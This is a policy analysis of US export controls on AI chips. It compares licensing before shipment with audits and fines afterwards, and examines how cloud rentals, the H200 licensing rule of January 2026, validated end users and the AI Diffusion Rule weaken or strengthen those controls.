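# Ex ante licensing and ex post audit of AI chips, and the limits of each in cloud computing

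## Approval before, checking after, and what renting changes

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale or transfer of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and buyers. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses.

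BIS controls chips mainly in two ways. It requires a licence before certain chips go to certain places (ex ante control), and it inspects, investigates and fines afterwards (ex post control). Both methods developed around equipment that is shipped and installed. Much AI work now runs on rented chips, and a company that rents out chips can replace one customer with another without moving the chips.

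### Chips, data centres and the parties to a rental

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. Leading models need so many of these chips that developers use data centres, buildings with the power, cooling and network links for large numbers of computers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of accelerators. Few developers can pay for such a building up front, so many rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its computers over a network. When the customer gets the computing power itself and decides what to run on it, this is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

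Heim and colleagues' definition covers companies that mostly supply themselves with computing power, such as Meta, so that an AI company cannot escape a duty by labelling its own usage internal. It excludes services that offer only a ready-made model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot uses a chip but cannot choose what kind of program it runs.

One rental can involve six parties. Suppose an investment company (the chip owner) buys 1,000 chips and places them in a building where a second company (the facility operator) supplies power and physical security. A third company (the cloud provider) runs the software that divides the machines among customers, and sells time on them. It sells a block of that time to a reseller, which sells it on to a small software firm (the customer named on the contract). The firm's own engineers may use the machines, or the firm may pass its login to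 a parent company abroad, which is then the final user. A large provider such as Microsoft or Google fills several of these roles itself, which leaves fewer parties to track. When the roles are separate, the facility operator knows how much power the machines draw, and the cloud provider knows which account is active and who pays for it, but perhaps only the customer knows who is using the machines.

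The owner of the chips got them through a separate supply chain, which can be just as long. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some buyers deal directly with designers such as Nvidia, the leading American AI chip company. Others buy from server makers such as Dell or Super Micro, or from small resellers supplied by a handful of large distributors. It matters a good deal in law that these resellers hand over hardware, while a reseller of computing time provides a password.

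### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, by any means. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country also counts, as a "deemed export". BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as the shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. American rules therefore still apply to a chip after it has been exported, and a foreign firm can break them by sending it to another country.

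Applied Materials' shipments of chip-making equipment from South Korea to China are an example of reexports. BIS concluded that the equipment was still an American product despite the work done in South Korea. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* gives the resulting civil penalty as $252,500,300.

Under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), an in-country transfer is a change in an item's end user (whoever finally uses it) or end use (what it is used for) within the same foreign country. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of enforcement at BIS, cites a $1.5 million penalty against the company Exyte Management for failing to prevent such transfers to parties on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

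BIS has held that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, because the customer receives a service and no item changes hands. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. On that reading, the provider remains the end user of the chips whoever logs in, so a provider in Malaysia that replaces one customer with another does not change the end user under the third definition. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips that they could not lawfully buy. A rule of November 2026 narrows this position for large rentals but does not abandon it.

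### What a seller has to know

Many duties under the EAR depend on what the seller knew. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are currently not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Diversion means moving an item to a place, user or use that BIS has not authorised.

Knowledge has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. In BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, it includes positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and "an awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will occur. BIS infers such awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. This definition has been in the EAR since 1996, and its wording matches that of the American law against bribing foreign officials. According to the New York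 University blog Compliance & Enforcement, the wording is aimed at wilful blindness, where a seller deliberately avoids finding out.

Day to day, this works through red flags, BIS's term for abnormal circumstances in a transaction that indicate an export may be headed for an inappropriate end use, end user or destination. An example would be a buyer with no visible business ordering a thousand servers. A red flag creates a duty to inquire, and deliberately avoiding the relevant facts does not protect the seller. BIS also prohibits anyone from proceeding with a transaction if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

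The standard is sensible but imprecise. Two honest compliance officers can assess the same new company in a free-trade zone and disagree about whether diversion is highly probable, and neither will know how a court would rule until there is a case.

### Before, after, and in between

The economists Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, distinguish ex ante policies, which affect an activity before it causes harm, from ex post policies, which affect it only once the harm has occurred. Their examples show that governments often use both. A drug maker must test a medicine before the regulator permits its sale, and must still pay patients whom the medicine injures. For chips, a licence requirement is ex ante, while a warehouse inspection, an audit of the books or a fine is ex post.

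Reporting falls between licensing and audit. An exporter must normally file the details of a shipment electronically before the goods leave, but nobody has to approve the filing. BIS treats it as a statement to the US government, and a falsehood in it may itself be a violation. The filing is mainly useful later, when an investigator compares it with what is actually in the building. A report does not block anything by itself, but without one the inspector may not know what to look for. Heim and colleagues likewise treat reporting by cloud providers as distinct from keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting customers off.

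Whether a control is ex ante or ex post also depends on the event in question. An identity check on a new cloud customer is ex ante for that rental but ex post for the export that put the chips in the data centre, perhaps three years earlier. Each new sign-up for a rented chip is another such event, while for a machine tool usually only the delivery matters.

### When approval does better than punishment

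Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when society should control a risk by setting rules in advance and when by making people pay for the harm they cause. He identified four factors. If private parties understand the risk better than the authority does, it is better to leave the judgement to them and hold them liable. The threat of liability is weak, however, when offenders might be unable to pay for the full harm or might never be sued, and both possibilities favour regulation. Administrative cost favours liability, since a regulator has to supervise everybody, whereas a court hears only the cases in which something went wrong.

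Three of the four factors are fairly easy to assess for chip shipments, and all three favour licensing. No company could pay for the harm from a shift in the military balance, and a shell company in a third country could hardly pay anything. Diversion is secret by design, so many offenders will never face a case. Large consignments of expensive hardware are few enough for officials to review. The fourth factor, knowledge, is harder to assess because the seller knows the customer, but the government may hold intelligence about the customer that the seller will never see.

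When chips are rented, the provider's knowledge advantage over a licensing officer grows because the provider can watch an account from day to day. Prior approval also costs more with every new customer. But offenders are no more able to pay than before, and no less likely to escape. The case for prior approval therefore remains, though approval becomes much harder to carry out.

Shavell wrote about accidents, where damages go to the victim and depend on the harm. His analysis fits export controls less closely, because a fine under the EAR goes to the state and depends on the value of the transaction. This makes ex post enforcement even weaker, since even a fine paid in full does not compensate for the harm.

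In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally advantageous because they fail for different reasons. Regulators lack perfect information, while liability is less effective when offenders escape suit or cannot pay. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reached a related conclusion based on uncertainty about what the law requires.

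Their model, which the 1987 working paper sets out in full, runs as follows. A firm takes some amount of precaution x at a cost C(x), and the expected cost of accidents, A(x), falls as x rises. The best level for society, x*, is the point at which a little more precaution costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents. A court will hold the firm liable only if x fell short of the legal standard, but the firm does not know beforehand where the court will put that standard. If R(x) is the probability of falling short, the firm chooses x to minimise

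C(x) + A(x) × R(x).

The firm now has two opposing incentives. Because R(x) is less than one, it expects to bear only part of the harm, which encourages too little precaution. But extra precaution also lowers its chance of being found liable, which encourages too much. If the firm is very unsure where the standard lies, a small increase in precaution barely changes that chance, so the first incentive dominates and the firm takes too little care. If it is nearly sure, the second dominates and it takes too much. A compulsory minimum always raises precaution, so it helps in the first case and does harm in the second. Where it helps, Kolstad and colleagues show that the best minimum is generally below x*, because the threat of liability induces the remaining precaution. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument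 needed an additional mild premise and supplied it.

The knowledge standard looks much like the uncertain legal standard of this model. An exporter decides how hard to look into a buyer without knowing how many red flags a court would consider enough to establish knowledge. Guidance from BIS narrows the uncertainty, though the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, notes in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties rise. If exporters are as unsure as that suggests, there is a good case for a licence requirement on top of fines, and the requirement would not need to be sufficient on its own.

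Kolstad and colleagues, however, assume that the authority enforces its minimum with certainty. Smugglers do not apply for licences, so ex ante control is only as effective against them as the ex post control that backs it up.

### The price of getting caught

How good is that? A violation pays, in expectation, when

gain > probability of detection × penalty,

where detection has to mean the whole sequence of finding the violation, proving it and collecting the money.

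BIS's *Penalties* puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025. According to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, it still applies because a government shutdown left the White House budget office without the price data for the usual inflation adjustment.

Suppose a dealer sells $10 million of chips to a forbidden buyer and makes $3 million more than on a lawful sale. The maximum fine is $20 million, so the sale is profitable on average if the chance of detection is below 3/20, or 15%. The threshold is the same for a deal ten times larger, because the gain and the fine grow together. It depends on the dealer's extra profit as a share of the sale price. If a buyer pays $20 million for chips that would lawfully sell for $10 million, the gain is $10 million,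 the maximum fine is $40 million and the threshold rises to 25%, so BIS would have to catch and fully fine one such dealer in four to remove the expected profit.

These figures assume the maximum penalty, which BIS seldom imposes. It did so against Applied Materials, which Mondaq calls uncommon. If BIS settled with the dealer for half the maximum, the first threshold would be 30% instead of 15%. Peters told Congress that the present fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", and the *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. The dealer's threshold would then fall to 7.5%. Doubling the chance of detection would lower the threshold by the same amount, and Peters also asked for more staff and money. He said that his office, on a budget of $87 million in fiscal year 2025, brought in $192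 million in penalties and over $81 million in criminal forfeitures. That is a good return, but it doesn't show how likely detection is, which depends on how many violations went unnoticed.

Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violator faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and an individual also faces up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from taking part in American exports, which could hurt a large manufacturer more than any fine. These penalties deter people whom the United States can arrest and firms that want to stay in business. But a reseller that exists for six months and has no other assets can lose only what is left in its bank account, so raising the maximum fine does not increase what it can pay.

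### Speed, quantity and time

The rules repeatedly use two measurements, total processing performance (TPP) and aggregate TPP. TPP is the EAR's measure of a chip's speed. It is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by length stops a designer from changing the score merely by quoting the speed for a different number format. If the results differ between formats, the highest counts. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of many chips, so 1,000 of these chips have an aggregate TPP of 16 million.

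TPP describes what the hardware could do. The amount of computing that somebody has actually used is a number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. If a customer rents the 1,000 chips for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) and keeps them at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the total is 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000, or about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer who rents the same chips for three days at the same utilisation gets a tenth of that. The aggregate TPP is 16 million in both cases, so an inspector could not tell the two rentals apart by counting chips.

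The cloud provider holds the records that would distinguish the two customers. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably work out how much computing a customer has used from billing information and basic technical data they already hold. BIS cannot learn this from the licence file. It approves a particular chip for a particular place and user on the day of the decision. Moving the chip later leaves physical evidence, such as an empty slot in the rack, but a rental can change the user at any moment without leaving any. The 1,000 chips might serve a hospital group on Monday and a front company for a weapons laboratory on Tuesday, while every serial number still matches the licence.

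## Licensing each shipment: the January 2026 rule on H200 chips for China

Nvidia's H200 is an AI chip one generation older than its Blackwell chips. It is still six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy, according to an estimate cited in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. The United States barred H200 exports to China until 2025, when President Trump said that he would allow sales to approved customers. BIS wrote that decision into the EAR with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026.

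Before the January 2026 rule, applications to send H200s to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse them unless the applicant gave a strong reason to approve. BIS now decides case by case, with no default answer, if the exporter certifies a list of facts about the chips, the American market and the buyer. An application still faces the presumption of denial if the exporter neither certifies these facts nor commits to doing so before shipment.

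### Which chips and which buyers

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, and a low rate leaves a fast processor waiting for data. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which would exclude new chips designed to fall just under the limits.

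Only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau qualify. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first, where they incur a 25% tariff, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A direct shipment from Taiwan would still face the presumption of denial, and so would a resale from one Chinese company to another, because BIS did not relax its policy on reexports and in-country transfers. The presumption also applies to shipments to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

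### From application to shipment

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company that also runs a cloud service. Nvidia applies for a license through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. BIS then consults "reviewing agencies", which the rule does not name. Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. Disputes go to more senior officials and can reach the President. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

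Nvidia has to show that the sale will not hurt American buyers. It tells BIS how many H200s it has shipped to customers in the United States. It certifies that the export will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that the Chinese order will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. There is also a ceiling on volume:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to customers in the United States.

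Both sides of the formula count the same model of chip, so China may receive one H200 for every two that go to American customers. The American total covers the period from the model's launch to the date of the application. If American customers had received 1.8 million H200s, the ceiling would be 900,000. If 890,000 had already gone to China, Nvidia's 20,000 would bring the total to 910,000 and exceed the ceiling.

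The American total that sets China's allowance never falls, because retired chips still count towards it. Tang and Tran note that American data centres are already retiring their H200s. They cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

An independent laboratory tests the chips in the United States before they are exported. The laboratory must have its headquarters there, and no company from Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China) may control it. It may earn nothing from the export except its fee. It tests a sample it chooses from the batch to confirm that the chips' speed, memory and connections to other chips are no better than Nvidia declared. Nvidia sends the laboratory's certificate to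 BIS before export.

The remaining conditions concern the buyer. Nvidia confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. It describes the physical security of the buyer's site and obtains a description of the buyer's "know your customer" (KYC) procedures, the checks the buyer uses to identify its own customers.

### Writing cloud customers into the licence

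The January rule leaves cloud rentals outside the EAR, but BIS controls the sale of the hardware and can attach conditions about renting to its approval.

Nvidia must give BIS a list of every intended IaaS customer that is located in, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It must also confirm that no military user or Entity List company will get remote access to the chips.

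If the buyer rents out computing power, Nvidia must verify further promises about what customers make with the chips. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the H200s (the numbers needed to run it) to an end user that the licence does not disclose. The buyer also may not give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained on the H200s. This last promise extends well beyond IaaS, since a military officer who types a question into the buyer's chatbot could be using such an algorithm.

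Some of these promises look hard to keep. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop it from doing so with a model it trained on licensed H200s.

The customer list suits a buyer that reserves its chips for a few large clients, but Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu run public clouds, where new customers keep signing up. The rule sets no timetable for updating the list, although an individual licence might. The list also depends on the buyer knowing who owns its customers. If a Russian company secretly owned a business that appeared to belong to a family in Thailand, that business would not be on the list.

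### What BIS can check before it approves

BIS has better evidence about the chips than about the people who will use them. The testing laboratory can measure an H200's speed and has no incentive to misreport it. Nvidia's American sales leave invoices and shipping records that BIS can examine in the United States. The promise about factory capacity is harder to check because it depends on what TSMC would have made in place of the exported chips.

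Most of what Nvidia tells BIS about the buyer's customers comes from the buyer. BIS can check the names against the Entity List and American intelligence, and it may find a suspicious owner. But it cannot establish that the customer list is complete, because most of the rentals have not happened yet. When Nvidia confirms that no military user will get remote access, it is promising that another company will behave a certain way for years in a building Nvidia does not control.

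### The case for licensing and the trouble with auditing it

Licensing acts before any harm is done and puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If BIS cannot tell who owns a buyer, it can refuse the licence, whereas an investigator with the same incomplete information could not prove a violation. Because the buyer needs the licence, BIS can also ask for information that no law would otherwise require a Chinese company to disclose, such as the names of its cloud customers.

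The licence records provide some evidence that this power matters. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved just over 879,000, or about 26%. Some of the remaining requests may have been pending rather than refused. The committee also criticises Nvidia, alleging that its requests relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. If the allegation is right, the application gave BIS a chance to examine those intermediaries before any chips left.

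Tang and Tran accept that the safeguards appear to offer a way to screen out prohibited users, but object that the conditions are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. A buyer can move the chips after import, and a shell company can conceal who benefits from them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, so it can be hard to tell which companies count as military users.

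The rule responds to this kind of objection only with a promise that BIS will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, and it does not name any. The objection has little force against the volume ceiling or the laboratory test, which BIS can check within the United States. Records in California, for example, can settle a question about Nvidia's American sales. The objection does seem correct about the conditions on remote users, because those records cannot identify the person behind a login in Shenzhen. If BIS finds out that the buyer has broken its promises, it can refuse to allow further sales, but it cannot retrieve the chips the buyer already has.

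Whether a buyer is considered military can change within a few months. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all received approvals, and all four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some recipients were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The list is separate from the EAR's definition of a military end user, so the approvals were not necessarily unlawful.

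Some critics object to the sales themselves. In January 2026 Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports. Better auditing would not address his objection, because a civilian company that uses its H200s exactly as promised still adds to China's computing power. Only the rule's volume ceiling limits that increase.

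### Approved, shipped and accepted

The committee's records cover approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025, shortly before the January rule, to May 2026. Inquisitr gives the exact total as 879,868 chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Baidu received approval for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

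The approval entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

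China's government was also restricting imports of the chips, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Its case-by-case import licences require each company to keep most of its US-licensed H200s outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000 H200s by August.

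In early November, about 600,000 more chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The article also repeats a July report that China could approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. According to Reuters, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

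Her figure is difficult to reconcile with the reported stockpile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. Yet in October a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $100,000 per chip. That unofficial price was about three times the price a year earlier, but even a third of it is far above $4,000. Nvidia may not have recorded the stored chips as sales yet, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high.

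Tens of thousands of licensed chips are known to have reached Chinese companies on the mainland. They are too few, and arrived too recently, to show whether the conditions on remote users work. The shortfall is weak evidence that American licensing works, because Beijing caused much of it.

Chinese companies have found other supplies. According to AsiaOne, small quantities of H200s have arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The 50% ceiling on H200s does not limit purchases of these cards. The January rule also does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in a foreign provider's data centre abroad. BIS addressed this gap ten months later in *Addressing Remote Access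 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Waiting for a decision

The 1995 executive order requires the government to decide an application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days. The 90 days do not include time spent on some checks of the buyer, so the wait can be longer.

Exporters complain that license reviews are too slow. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, whose members do business in China. Among firms with products stuck in review, 82% said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. If they are right, exporters lose sales during long reviews and China gets the products anyway. The respondents have an interest in faster approvals, however. The survey also covers many kinds of goods, and its result applies less well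 to the H200, which has capabilities that Chinese chips do not yet match.

A review of one to three months is tolerable for a shipment of 20,000 chips that will run for years, but too slow for a cloud customer who wants 100 of those chips for a weekend. If BIS had to review each such customer, the work would be finished or moved to another provider long before the agencies replied. BIS can avoid some of this delay by approving a data centre in advance, so its operator does not need a new licence for every shipment.

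## Approving the data centre in advance: validated end users and the AI Diffusion Rule

A validated end user (VEU) is a company that BIS has vetted in advance and put on a public list. Exporters can then send certain goods to its listed addresses without a licence for each shipment. The original programme covers buyers in China and India. Some entries date back to 2007, including the one for Applied Materials' Chinese subsidiary.

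BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024 with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). A data centre can apply from any country to which advanced chip exports need a licence, except those in Country Group D:5, so a company in the United Arab Emirates could apply but one in China could not. Approval covers nearly everything on the EAR's control list that a data centre needs, apart from some military, missile-technology and crime-control items.

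A company that BIS has approved may move the chips between its own approved sites in the same country, but it may not transfer them to another company there, and it needs separate permission to send them abroad. BIS expected only about ten applications, so it evidently had large operators in mind.

### What the applicant discloses

The End-User Review Committee decides on each application. According to BIS, it consists of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with Commerce as chair. The committee also considers whether the applicant's government has given the United States assurances about the safe use of the chips, so it may reject a well-run company whose government has not done so.

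The applicant gives BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. It also estimates how much computing power its various uses require. BIS could compare that estimate with the size of the order and ask questions if, say, a company wanted 20,000 chips for customers who needed 5,000. A cloud provider must also explain how it identifies its customers and controls what they can access.

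The applicant describes any business or corporate ties to organisations on American blacklists, including the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists. When one company owns the chips, another guards the building and a third runs the software, the owner of the chips applies, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS's January 2025 guidance for a revised version of the programme. If the owner cannot vouch for something itself, it tells BIS which other companies are involved, and BIS may then require it to obtain written assurances from them.

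BIS's security questions cover who can enter the building, how guards or cameras monitor it, and which employees can log in to the machines. BIS also asks for the network design, the plan for recording system activity, and the procedures for vetting staff and reporting incidents.

An approved company receives a letter with conditions that depend on the risk. BIS's examples include admitting American inspectors, denying access to people who work for countries of concern, and promising not to provide those countries, or companies of concern, with computing power above a set threshold. The promise covers rentals, so a provider that breaks it by renting out computing power risks its own supply of chips, even if the rental would otherwise have been lawful.

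### How approval is withdrawn

The application remains binding after approval. BIS treats it as a continuing statement of fact, and the company must promptly report any material change. The company must also report twice a year, keep records, and let BIS review them on site when asked.

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an approval, wholly or in part. It used this power in December 2024, when it published removals from the VEU programme alongside its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A company that loses its status can still seek ordinary licences, but its suppliers have to wait for them.

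Revocation stops only future shipments, so the threat should worry a cloud provider that plans to buy new chips every year much more than a company that already has all the chips it wants. Most cloud providers need to keep buying, which makes revocation a stronger sanction than its limit to future shipments may suggest.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to build a worldwide system around this kind of approval. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. The scope of its exceptions depended on the buyer's location, the size of the order and the security requirements the buyer accepted.

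Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, kept nearly free access to AI chips. A buyer there had to sign a certification, which the exporter sent to BIS before the first shipment. Among other things, the buyer promised not to let a company from outside the group rent enough computing power to train one of the most advanced AI models unless BIS agreed. The existing restrictions for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5 did not change.

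Most of the new rules applied to the remaining countries, well over a hundred, including India and Poland. Buyers there had three ways to get chips.

Small orders needed no licence. One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year this way, according to comments on the rule by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chip industry's trade body. That is roughly 1,700 H200s, each with a TPP of about 15,800. The exporter had to notify BIS. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But ten companies that concealed a common owner could together have ordered about 17,000 chips a year.

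A larger order needed a licence and counted against a ceiling for the whole country, which BIS set at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H200s, for 2025 to 2027. Once licensed orders reached the ceiling, BIS would review further applications with a presumption of denial.

The last route was validated status, which BIS divided into national and universal. Companies from anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5 could apply to become a national VEU, which would give them their own allocation in a particular country. Universal status was for companies from the United States and the eighteen favoured places, and it would let a firm such as Microsoft build in many countries under one approval. Chips sent to either kind of company would not count towards the host country's ceiling. In return, the companies accepted stricter security, including FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for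 cloud services.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, and BIS added red-flag guidance about them. This mattered to IaaS providers because a customer can train a model on rented chips, copy the weights abroad and cancel the rental.

### How an order would have counted

Suppose a Malaysian company without validated status ordered 10,000 H200s for a new data centre. The order would come to

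10,000 × 15,800 = 158 million TPP.

That is far above the limit for small orders, so the seller would need a licence. If BIS granted it, the order would use 158/790, or 20%, of Malaysia's three-year ceiling. Four more orders of the same size, from this company or any other, would use up the rest.

If the company became a national VEU before placing a second order, the second 10,000 chips would count against the company's own allocation, and Malaysia would still have 632 million TPP for other buyers. A local university's order for 1,000 chips (15.8 million TPP) would not count against Malaysia's ceiling either, because only licensed orders did.

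### Why put a ceiling on a whole country?

Training the most advanced AI models takes very large clusters of chips, so BIS reasoned that a limit on quantity could keep such clusters out of risky places while hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses continued to buy what they needed. A licence requirement that covered only some countries was also easy to avoid. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that needed no licence. A worldwide requirement would at least let BIS see where large consignments went, and the limit gave data centre operators a reason to seek validated status and accept its security conditions.

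For rented chips, a ceiling also guarantees a limit on losses without any knowledge of the customers, which a customer list cannot do. Even if BIS failed to notice that a provider in Malaysia had rented all its licensed chips to a Chinese company, the loss from licensed orders could not exceed 50,000 H200s or their equivalent.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applied to each country separately, with no ceiling on a customer's total across countries. A customer could rent from Malaysian, Indian and Brazilian providers at the same time, and ten countries' ceilings add up to half a million H200s. The rule also did not restrict people who used advanced models through applications, since BIS wanted the benefits of AI to spread even to places the chips did not reach.

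### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a "significant rethink". Its members sell the chips, so it had an interest in the outcome, but several of its criticisms are sound.

If five orders can exhaust a country's shared ceiling, each buyer has an incentive to apply early and ask for more than it needs, partly to shut out competitors. The association pointed out that a single large cloud company could take a country's whole allocation. That seems right, and BIS would have found it hard to prevent without judging each applicant's real needs, which a ceiling is meant to make unnecessary.

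The uniform ceiling was also hard to defend. India's limit was the same as Luxembourg's, although India has roughly 2,000 times as many people. The association also complained that the favoured group left out "more than twenty" NATO allies, such as Poland and Czechia. The actual number is 19, but BIS still had to explain why it didn't trust these military allies as buyers of chips.

Some of the trouble came from how chips were counted, since a replacement for a failed chip could count as new capacity. Under another rule, published a day after the Diffusion Rule, many unfinished chips were presumed to be advanced AI chips. The association warned that the same chip could therefore count against several countries' limits as it moved between factories for manufacture, packaging and testing. A country with a large packaging industry might reach its limit without gaining any data centres.

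The complaint that the small-order limit would soon be outdated is less convincing. The association said that some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP within two years. At that rate, the limit of 26.9 million TPP would soon cover about 425 chips instead of 1,700, but those 425 chips would do as much computing as the 1,700 had. The limit becomes tighter only if ordinary customers need more computing than before, which they probably do.

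The association also predicted that universal status would produce a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, and that frustrated buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba. Intensive vetting does favour companies with large legal departments. This is partly an advantage for BIS, which has fewer companies to supervise, but it would have disadvantaged smaller providers.

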